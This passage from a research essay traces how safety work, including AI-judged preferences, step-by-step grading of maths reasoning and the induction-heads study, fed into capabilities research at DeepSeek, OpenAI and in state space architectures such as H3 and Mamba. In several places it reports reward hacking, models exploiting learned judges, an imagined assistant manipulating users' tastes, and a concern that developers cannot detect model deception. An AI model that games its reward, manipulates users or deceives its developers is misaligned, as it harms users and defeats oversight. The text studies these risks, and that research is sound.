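The paper used AI labels only to reduce harm, but a model can also compare answers for usefulness. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An earlier DeepSeek model compared pairs of answers to general questions, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept the pairs with a clear winner, made sure winners and losers had similar lengths overall, and trained a reward model on the resulting 66,000 pairs.

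In the last round of training, which included this reward, R1's score on the preference test ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard gain can't all be attributed to the AI judge, since the round also used other rewards and data. ArenaHard is also a favourable test for this reward, because an AI model scores the answers and DeepSeek had labelled its training pairs with a prompt in ArenaHard's format. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked reward hacking.

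That prompt format is also the best clue to where DeepSeek got the method. The format came from a benchmark in which models judge one another, not from a constitution, so the method's similarity to Anthropic's work is not evidence that DeepSeek derived it from that work. The line of descent is clearer within Anthropic. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes AI feedback as an early step in handing oversight to AI systems, followed by model-written tests and model-assisted searches for bad behaviour. He suspects that Anthropic now relies on AI help so widely that it cannot reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

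### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Process supervision grades each step of a solution, while outcome supervision grades only the result. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. It crosses out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, so outcome supervision gives full reward and training makes crossing out digits more likely. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3. Someone grading the steps would have marked the crossing-out as wrong in the first problem.

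*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of a model reaching the right answer with faulty reasoning. In the problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model rewarded only for final answers correctly got 12, but its working included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

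Safety researchers worried more about manipulation than about bad arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, including Irving, imagined an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no reward when their tastes later change, so training does not encourage it to change them. The same argument applies to a system that could seize control of its own scoring. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, had made the general case earlier in 2022 under the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes".

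A drawback of process supervision is that people must understand the steps they grade. An engineer can measure a computer chip's power use without knowing why its layout works, but grading each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues also warned that a model's written steps may not reflect the reasoning inside the network. Process supervision rewards written steps that people endorse, which helps less if the network's actual reasoning is different.

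### Testing step-by-step grading

DeepMind tested the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers counted wrong answers and, among the right ones, how often people found a mistake in the working. Each system generated 96 solutions per problem, then selected one by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model.

| Training, and how the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Flawed working among right answers |
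|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers; reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions; reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions; reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from people's worked solutions barely improved the answers, but it greatly reduced the flawed reasoning behind them. The answer-trained reward model did surprisingly well at judging individual steps. It had learned only whether solutions ended correctly, yet its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with labels for the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to spot a bad step than to work out the answer. They cautioned that mathematics may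 be unusual, because a bad step there normally spoils the result, whereas manipulating a user may improve it. The figures for flawed working are also rough, because they rest on 200 problems per system, and the 3.5% figure ranges from 0.5% to 6.5% depending on the rater.

OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-4 before any RLHF and used MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Contractors labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each of these contained at least one error that the reward model had missed.

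The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. If it gave the three steps of the 16/64 solution 0.98, 0.05 and 0.95, the solution would score about 0.05. A single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. Length also lowers the score a little, so a solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores about 0.82.

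GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution scored highest by a reward model trained on individual reasoning steps was correct 78.2% of the time. This model beat both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

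The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so this was not a clean test. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained reward model, instead of contractors, labelled the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. A few step labels also worked about as well as many outcome labels, which may explain why DeepMind had found so little difference in final answers.

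Lightman and colleagues, who included Leike and Schulman, argued that process supervision was safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They reported that it had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, and hoped this would persuade developers to adopt it. They used the reward model only to choose among solutions GPT-4 had already written, and deliberately did not use it to train GPT-4 to solve problems. The experiment therefore showed better use of GPT-4's existing ability.

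### Why DeepSeek went back to checking answers

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) then used step grades as rewards during training, and produced the grades without human labellers. A model completes a partial solution several times, and the last step of that partial solution gets a good label if those attempts reach the right answer. Training against these labels raised a small model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. But replacing human labels in this way removed much of the safety argument, because a step could now get a good label for leading to right answers, whether or not anyone would endorse it. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 would get a good label because it gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though the method is invalid.

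DeepSeek followed this recipe in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and found that rewarding each step worked better than rewarding only the answer. It also reported that about 20% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset were wrong. Up to this point, the influence of the safety work is well documented.

Then DeepSeek changed course. For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, it used an automatic check of the final answer or a set of tests for computer code, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Nothing graded the reasoning. For each question the model makes 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward counts relative to the others:

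Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four attempts are right (reward 1) and twelve are wrong (reward 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training then strengthens the right attempts with a weight of +1.73 and weakens the wrong ones with a weight of −0.58. A mistaken step inside a right attempt gets the same +1.73 as the rest of the attempt. Even with this crude signal, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches without any examples of how to do so.

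*DeepSeek-R1* lists step-level reward models among DeepSeek's "unsuccessful attempts". In general reasoning, it is hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins, and harder to tell whether a step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, and that retraining the reward model to keep up is expensive. It still considered step grading good for choosing among finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

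DeepSeek was familiar with the idea it rejected. Peiyi Wang, the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, was one of two researchers whom DeepSeek credits with showing that rewarding only final answers could produce long reasoning. The 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for testing in their earlier work became a standard benchmark, on which R1 scored 97.3%.

DeepSeek also showed that the recipe did not depend on copying a reasoning model. It applied the recipe to a small mathematical model released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024. The trained version scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the model developer's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that answer checking is sufficient with a suitable starting model, but it does not show how soon DeepSeek would have pursued the idea without o1's example.

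### What is public about o1

OpenAI has said that reinforcement learning was central to o1, but has published little about what earned a reward. Three months after o1's release, the forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* still found few credible reports of how OpenAI trained its reasoning models.

The clearest link between o1 and process supervision is that some of the same researchers worked on both. OpenAI's published credits for o1 list Lightman, Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe, three of the main researchers on "Let's Verify Step by Step", among the foundational contributors. They probably used what they had learned about checking mathematical reasoning, but their involvement does not show that OpenAI rewarded o1 for individual reasoning steps during training. Cobbe had also led the 2021 project that introduced GSM8K and trained reward models using final answers. OpenAI was therefore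 interested in checking mathematical solutions before it worked on step labels, and that interest would probably have continued without the safety argument.

The forum post objected to rewarding results for much the same reason that others had favoured grading steps. Its author accepted RLHF, which mostly makes existing ability more useful, but feared training that rewards a model for solving hard problems. Such training encourages planning, and rewarding only results gives a model no incentive to write down its true reasoning. One commenter replied that, at any given level of ability, a weaker model that reasons at length in readable text is easier to oversee than a stronger one that reasons internally. The author answered that the level of ability can't be treated as fixed, because this training raises it. The commenter's comparison helps in choosing between two equally able systems, but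 it doesn't justify building a more able one.

### Verifiers for mathematical proofs

A proof has no final number to check against an answer key, so DeepSeek returned to learned judges in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier that lists a proof's faults and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0 under a written rubric. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs.

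This left a loophole, since the verifier could give a bad proof the right mark but invent the faults. The researchers trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the mark. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself.

The model that writes proofs must also mark its own work. If it follows the required format, its reward is

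R = 0.76 × (proof's mark) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (quality of its self-criticism)

A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect earns 0. If the model instead rates the proof as worthless and explains why, it earns 0.24, so the scoring still rewards honesty about failure. A perfect proof with a sound self-assessment earns 1.

As the proofs improved, human marking became slow. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check any faults the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human markers. The method relied on a criticism being easier to check than to find, which is also the hope behind debate and other forms of scalable oversight. With a lot of computing for each problem, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120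 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

This is close to what safety researchers had proposed, but there is little documented connection. Shao and colleagues present the work as a way to make models better at mathematics, and cite o1 and R1 but neither Constitutional AI nor the two main studies of process supervision. Shao had led *DeepSeekMath*, which used step rewards, and so was familiar with those earlier ideas. They may well have helped, but the need to mark proofs would have given any ambitious mathematics group a strong reason to train a verifier anyway.

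### Tasks without an answer key

Ngo forecasts that using scalable oversight to grade tasks nobody can currently verify may be "the next big capabilities bottleneck". He thinks most such work will be good enough to produce valuable training data for current models, but not to oversee much more capable ones reliably.

DeepSeek's experience supports the first part of the forecast. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had no reward that stayed reliable through long training, so it relied on human-made examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It described building better reward models for such tasks as an open problem. If the lack of such models is the bottleneck, a safety researcher who finds a reliable way to judge essays or research plans will also remove an obstacle to training more capable models.

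*BioPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to judge each step of a biological laboratory protocol. Others had already built similar verifiers for science and medicine. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution succeeds, and reports that the verifier also gets better at checking individual steps. Uesato and colleagues had noticed a similar effect four years earlier, and it could reduce the need for expensive step labels. Both papers cite Lightman and colleagues, so this line of research explicitly builds on process supervision.

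Other work from the same year suggests why the bottleneck may last. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that step-level reward models help a model learn which parts of its reasoning to change, but that the model can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), learned step judges are opaque and can be gamed, which are problems that automatic answer checks had removed. The paper replaces these judges with programmed checks on each step, which work only where someone can specify in advance what a valid step looks like.

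The second part of Ngo's forecast is harder to test, because it concerns work that people cannot check themselves. DeepSeek's mathematicians could still read the final competition proofs and confirm the marks. But if a verifier and the model it trains both come to accept the same subtle error in work beyond any expert, the reward will keep rising without anyone knowing about the error.

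## From induction heads to state space language models

Human feedback and step grading affect what a model can do because they are ways of training it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, so it can advance capabilities only if someone uses its findings to build something. The best-documented case began when Anthropic's interpretability team described a small mechanism that copies patterns. Within two years, three papers on faster alternatives to the transformer had cited that work.

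Anthropic studied induction heads for safety reasons. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would let researchers address safety problems more systematically and anticipate those of more powerful models. They also wanted to know how a model learns from the text in its context, because this learning makes its behavior harder to predict after a long text.

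### How an induction head works

An induction head completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. For example, if each word is one token, predicting "Potter" after "Harry Potter smiled. Then Harry" requires the network to find the earlier "Harry" and copy the token that followed it. Matching "Harry" with "Harry" finds only the earlier "Harry", and the token to copy is one position later, so two attention heads in different layers work together to find it.

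The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token into the one after it, so the position of "Potter" also records that "Harry" came before. The head in the later layer, called the induction head, forms a query at the final "Harry" that matches any token preceded by "Harry". "Potter" matches, and the head copies it, which makes "Potter" a more likely next token. An ordinary one-layer transformer has no such mechanism, because each token's key contains no information about the token before it.

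The rule works whatever A and B are, even if they never occurred together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore searched for induction heads using repeated random sequences of tokens, where memorised facts don't help. A head qualified if it attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence and made the model more likely to predict that token next.

Copying can also make a model's predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once a model had formed induction heads, it got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because it predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" again.

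### The link to learning from context

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Olsson and colleagues measured it more broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference in loss was less than 0.15 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms). It then rose quickly to about 0.4, meaning the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start.

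Most of this improvement came in a short period, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, when induction heads also formed. The change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall training curve. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never developed much in-context learning. The pattern held across dozens of models, but timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Models may learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

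The researchers therefore changed the transformer so that induction heads would be easier to form. In each head, they replaced a token's key with a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

kⱼ ← σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. The key for "Potter" now contains some of the key for "Harry", so the first of the two heads is no longer necessary. One-layer models with this "smeared key" did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

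They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such results for their largest models, where they rated their evidence as correlational and of medium strength. The experiments make a strong case that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. It is less certain that these heads account for most of it in large models, the claim that later attracted designers of new architectures.

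### A memory that does not grow

Those designers wanted to reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Attention compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens, so a text of N tokens requires N(N + 1)/2 comparisons in each head. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. While a transformer writes, it also has to store keys and values for every token it has already read or written, in a *KV cache* that grows with each new token.

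A state space model instead keeps a memory of fixed size. At each step it updates the memory x using the new input u, then computes an output y:

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

A determines how much of the old memory the model keeps, B how the new input changes it, and C what the model reads out. D passes some of the input directly to the output. Once the model has updated x, it can discard the input, so the thousandth token takes no more computation to produce than the tenth.

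Older recurrent networks also carried a memory forward, but they were slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before. The update here is linear, which avoids the wait. If the memory starts empty, multiplying out the steps gives

yᵢ = (CB + D)·uᵢ + CAB·uᵢ₋₁ + CA²B·uᵢ₋₂ + …

Each output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights depend only on how long ago each input came. This is a convolution, and a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, computes all the outputs together in time proportional to N log N for a text of N tokens. A text of 10,000 tokens then takes about 13 times as long as one of 1,000, instead of 100 times.

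This property is also a weakness. Suppose the memory is a single number, A is 0.9 and B is 1. After ten more tokens, any input has faded to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original strength, whether it was a character's name or the word "the". Real models have many such numbers that fade at different rates, but within each one the name fades as fast as every other word. State space models did very well on audio and other continuous signals, but much less well on text.

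### H3 and the recall tests

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested state space models on two artificial tasks to find out what they lacked. In the *induction head* task, a special marker appears once within a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In *associative recall*, the model reads pairs of keys and values, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the keys, and must give that key's value. If the key is "a", the right answer is 2.

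They tested two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, along with their own design, H3. They then trained larger versions on ordinary web text and measured *perplexity* (lower is better). A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
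|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. H3 supplies both by combining two state space layers with multiplication:

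output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

The layer computes Q, K and V from the input much as attention does. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The shift layer is a short memory in which every entry moves down one place at each step, so it can reproduce the previous input. The diagonal layer can hold information for the rest of the text.

One part of the layer handles the key "a" in "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a". K is 1 at each "a" and 0 elsewhere. The shift layer delays this signal by one step, so it is 1 at the token "2". Multiplying the delayed signal by V therefore lets "2" into the diagonal layer and blocks "4", "3" and "1". The diagonal layer stores the "2". Q is also 1 only at "a", so the stored value comes out when "a" appears again at the end.

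Like the first head in Anthropic's mechanism, the shift layer gives each token information about the one before. It also resembles the smeared key. Fu and colleagues did not say that they had copied either one, and they took the multiplications from *linear attention*, an earlier approximation of attention that needs less compute. But they wrote that Olsson's paper had inspired their tasks, which they "designed to mimic the in-context learning capability of large language models". They also adapted the paper's two-head construction to show how attention can solve associative recall.

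The perplexity results support the idea that recall matters, but less clearly than Fu and colleagues suggested. H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, but S4D had worse perplexity on real text than Gated State Spaces despite beating it at both recall tasks. When two ordinary attention layers were added to H3 and Gated State Spaces, both beat the transformer, and Gated State Spaces, which had failed the recall tests, was only 0.2 perplexity points behind H3. A little attention therefore seems to provide most of the benefit that H3's special design was meant to provide.

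Fu and colleagues scaled up the version with two attention layers to 2.7 billion weights. On the Pile, a large collection of text, it reached a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. A version with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. These larger models also depended on a faster method of computing the convolutions on graphics chips, which was unrelated to interpretability.

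### Hyena removes the last attention layers

The two remaining attention layers led some of the same researchers to ask whether language required comparing every pair of tokens. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) cited Olsson's paper as part of the evidence that attention uses only a small portion of its capacity for such comparisons. Interpretability research had therefore given the researchers both a reason to think that a replacement requiring less computation might exist and a way to test one.

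Their design, Hyena, alternates long convolutions with multiplication. In the version with two rounds, the output is

y = x² ⊙ ( h² ∗ ( x¹ ⊙ ( h¹ ∗ v ) ) )

where v, x¹ and x² come from the input (the superscripts are labels, not powers), h¹ and h² are learned filters that stretch over the whole text, and ∗ is convolution. H3 is the special case in which state space models generate the filters. In Hyena, a small neural network generates them, which allows more varied filters without a separate weight for every position in the text.

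The team chose among filters by testing them on recall and similar tasks, which they made harder by using longer texts and more kinds of token. The tests took at most a few minutes to run. Poli and colleagues found that models ranked the same way on these tasks as on the Pile, so such tests could help researchers reject weak designs before starting a large training run. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97% and H3 scored less than 1%. A transformer scored 27% at 64,000 tokens. Two layers of attention can solve the task in principle, so the transformer was probably hard to train at that length. Some of the other low scores may have the same explanation.

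On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million weights nearly matched a GPT-style transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and used almost 20% less computing. Hyena was slower than a highly optimised version of attention on short texts, but twice as fast at about 8,000 tokens and a hundred times as fast at 64,000.

The paper describes its tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". In a blog post with the same title, Poli and colleagues wrote that the work "would not have been possible without", among other things, "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". None of the three architecture papers gives interpretability as much credit as this post. But in the same sentence Poli and colleagues acknowledged earlier work on long-sequence models and convolutions, and in the post they credited H3 with the groundwork for designing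 models through artificial tasks.

### Mamba selects what to remember

Hyena and H3 still used filters that stayed the same whatever the text contained. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) identified this as a basic limitation and made the memory's update depend on the current token. Albert Gu had helped develop the earlier state space models, and Tri Dao was joint lead author of H3.

In the simplest case, their update becomes

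gₜ = σ(w·xₜ + b)

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + gₜ·xₜ

where h is now the memory, x the input and g a gate between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. If g is 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its memory intact. If g is 1, it replaces the old memory with the new token. With the fixed rate of 0.9 from the earlier example, a name fades to half a percent of its strength after 50 filler words. A model that sets g to 0 for filler can keep the name indefinitely.

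This flexibility makes the weights on past inputs depend on the text, so the model can no longer use one fixed convolution. Gu and Dao replaced it with a parallel scan, a method of combining many steps at once, and wrote it so that the large intermediate results stayed in the chip's fastest memory. Older recurrent networks already had gates that depended on the input, but the efficient implementation made the idea practical for a state space model of this size.

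Mamba did well on the tests that had motivated it. In *selective copying*, a model must repeat certain tokens in order and skip the filler scattered randomly between them. An H3 model was right 57% of the time, which rose to 99.7% with Mamba's selective layer inside it. On an induction task, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Mamba was still perfect at just over a million tokens, while no other model stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. They could test the attention models only up to 16,384 tokens, because longer sequences did not fit in memory.

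A commenter in a forum discussion of Mamba called that result a bit misleading, because Mamba still can't copy an arbitrary amount of text. The induction test requires a model to remember very little, however long the sequence is, but repeating a whole passage requires memory that grows with the passage's length. Each random token from a vocabulary of 16 carries 4 bits, so repeating 1,000 of them requires 4,000 bits. A transformer stores more as the text gets longer, but a model with a fixed memory must eventually run out of room.

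On ordinary language, Mamba matched a strong modern transformer recipe at sizes from about 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. A version with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3% on common-sense and reading tests. Pythia, a family of public transformers trained on the same data, scored 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% at 6.9 billion. The comparison with the stronger recipe stopped at 1.3 billion, so it is less clear how Mamba compares with the best transformers at larger sizes. Mamba also generated text up to five times as fast as a transformer.

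Gu and Dao wrote that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks", and named selective copying and induction heads. They cited Olsson's paper for the induction heads task, which they called "surprisingly predictive of the in-context learning ability of LLMs". Selective copying came from older research on recurrent networks, and much of Mamba's overall structure came from H3.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

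In 2023, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* started an argument about whether H3 was a reason not to publish interpretability research. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan assessed Mamba in a forum post in March 2024 and doubted that mechanistic interpretability had "that much Shapley here". The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. If two founders each needed the other, each would get half the credit, whereas the usual counterfactual test would give each of them all of it.

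Chan was doubtful because studying how models handle toy tasks was not a new idea, and because Gu and Dao had not used Anthropic's measure of induction or its test with repeated random tokens. Earlier work supports his first reason. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) lists associative recall experiments on neural networks going back to 2014, and Fu and colleagues cited a 2016 paper for the task. Researchers could therefore have given these tests to a state space model without knowing about induction heads.

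Even so, Chan called this line of work "the strongest argument" that mechanistic interpretability produces concrete capabilities advances as a side effect. He and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, had previously argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the best models. He thought Mamba had substantially weakened that argument.

Interpretability research probably helped mainly by showing which existing test mattered. The recall task was eight years old when H3 appeared, but state space models built for language were still failing it. Anthropic's paper gave researchers a reason to believe that failing such a simple test could explain poor performance on real text, which was useful guidance for a group with many possible tests and limited computing. But the H3 researchers already had the models and a strong practical reason to make them work on text, and might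 soon have found the same weakness another way.

### What made Mamba succeed at recall

Arora and colleagues used interpretability methods to find out how the new architectures solve associative recall. They trained small two-layer models on a much harder version of the task than Fu's, with 32 pairs in each text and 8,192 kinds of token instead of 10. At its best size, a transformer gave the right answer a probability of 100%. Based, a Stanford design that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, reached 99%. Mamba reached 90% and DeltaNet, another form of linear attention, 85%. Hyena reached 30% and H3 less than 2%. Larger models might do better, but H3 did worst here even though its designers had built it to solve this task. Passing the easy version evidently did not mean that H3 could solve the hard one.

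To see how a model solved the task, the researchers changed one token in the text and then tested which of the model's original internal states would restore the right answer. In the text "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3, but the model could no longer answer if they replaced the first "C". They then copied the model's internal state at one position from a run on the original text into the run on the changed text. If copying the state at the "3" restores the right answer, the model must have stored there the fact that "C" came just before, as the two heads in Anthropic's mechanism do. The transformer and Based worked this way.

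Mamba at first appeared to link and retrieve the pair within a single layer, because a repair at the "3" between its two layers had no effect. But each Mamba layer contains a short convolution that mixes a token with the three before it, ahead of the state space part. When Arora and colleagues narrowed this convolution to the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task, but it succeeded when the convolution also covered one previous token. The convolution links the key to its value, and the state space part then retrieves the answer. In most of the successful models, the convolution carried the key's information one step past the value, to the next key, which is unusual but serves the same purpose.

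Gu and Dao had attributed Mamba's success on their induction test to its selective memory, but on associative recall the selective memory was not enough without the short convolution. Mamba seems to have taken that convolution from H3. Fu and colleagues had added a shift layer to H3 to pass the recall tests, and Gu and Dao describe this layer as a local convolution. The part of H3 most clearly connected to induction heads therefore seems to have been kept in Mamba, which strengthens the case for giving interpretability some of the credit. The case is still modest, because short convolutions are among the oldest components of neural networks.

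The convolution also matters less when the linked items are further apart. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which a variable number of other words can separate the linked items, as in real sentences. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every size tested. Without its short convolution, the largest Mamba model still gave the right answer a probability of 93%, and it formed a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's.

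### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Developers have mostly combined the new layers with attention instead of replacing it altogether. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) traces these hybrids from the version of H3 with two attention layers to Jamba, which uses Mamba layers, and Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi Linear combines a form of linear attention with a compressed form of full attention. Linear attention also has a fixed-size memory, but it came from attempts to simplify attention, so Kimi Linear is at most a partial descendant of Mamba.

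Hybrids mainly reduce the memory and computation needed for long texts. In a hybrid with three fixed-memory layers for every full-attention layer, only a quarter of the layers store keys and values for the whole text, so the KV cache is about a quarter of its usual size. The number of comparisons between tokens also falls by three-quarters, though it still grows with the square of the text's length. The attention layers can retrieve an exact name or number that a fixed memory may have lost. An earlier report from the same project, the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), cites a hybrid with 8 billion weights, built on Mamba's successor, as evidence that a modest amount of attention is enough for strong reasoning over long texts.

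The team behind the research model Olmo Hybrid also reported better quality. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, they concluded that "hybrid models dominate transformers" on benchmarks and long texts, and argued that a hybrid can learn more kinds of function than a pure transformer. They called for wider adoption, which suggests that hybrids were not yet standard.

In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 59 releases from 14 model families up to September 2026. They found that developers increasingly mixed different kinds of layer but had not settled on one design. They also compared 11 of the strongest open-weight models and found that direct retrieval of earlier tokens, which a model with only a fixed-size memory cannot do, was still important.

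The spread of hybrids makes this line of research more important than it looked in 2023, but it doesn't increase interpretability's share of the credit by much. Gated State Spaces performed poorly on the recall tests, yet its hybrid version was almost as good as H3's. In the 2024 discussion of Mamba, another commenter pointed to several newer designs and similarly concluded that once a model has some attention, its other layers don't have to be as good as Mamba's. Developers can also make models process long texts more efficiently without any layers of this kind. DeepSeek-V4.1 (2026) keeps attention throughout, but each token attends to only part of a compressed record of the text, and the model reuses some stored information from one layer to the next.

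## Later uses of interpretability and the debate over publishing it

Before Mamba, researchers were already arguing about whether to publish work like Anthropic's study of induction heads. H3 had alarmed some safety researchers on Twitter, because interpretability seemed to have helped someone build a more capable kind of model. In April 2023, Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, who soon afterwards co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, responded with *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They thought the answer had to vary by project. They recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and showing riskier findings to a few trusted people first.

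Several people in this debate made predictions, and later work has tested some of them.

### Reasons to keep findings private

Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability could advance capabilities in several ways. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might accidentally make it more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. A finding might also inspire a better design, as had already happened with induction heads. Two recent papers cited induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors had confirmed the influence. Tools for looking inside a model might also help developers find and fix its faults faster.

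There were almost no other recorded effects, but Hobbhahn and Chan did not find this very reassuring. Better tools would probably help both safety and capabilities, so the lack of effects might only mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to help either. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact. Their example was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A breakthrough in understanding superposition could make models much easier to interpret, but it could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computing power. Publishing five minor results without doing harm would therefore not show that a major one was safe to publish.

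Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made a related argument earlier that month in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to improve safety substantially, they would find major capabilities improvements first, and would need to have started working privately by then. He wanted people at different organisations to share results freely after promising not to use them to build more capable systems. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

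One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that works about as well as GPT-2. Developers had found existing architectures largely by guesswork, so the contributor thought this understanding would probably lead to massive improvements. If that is right, the absence of capabilities gains is also a bad sign for safety.

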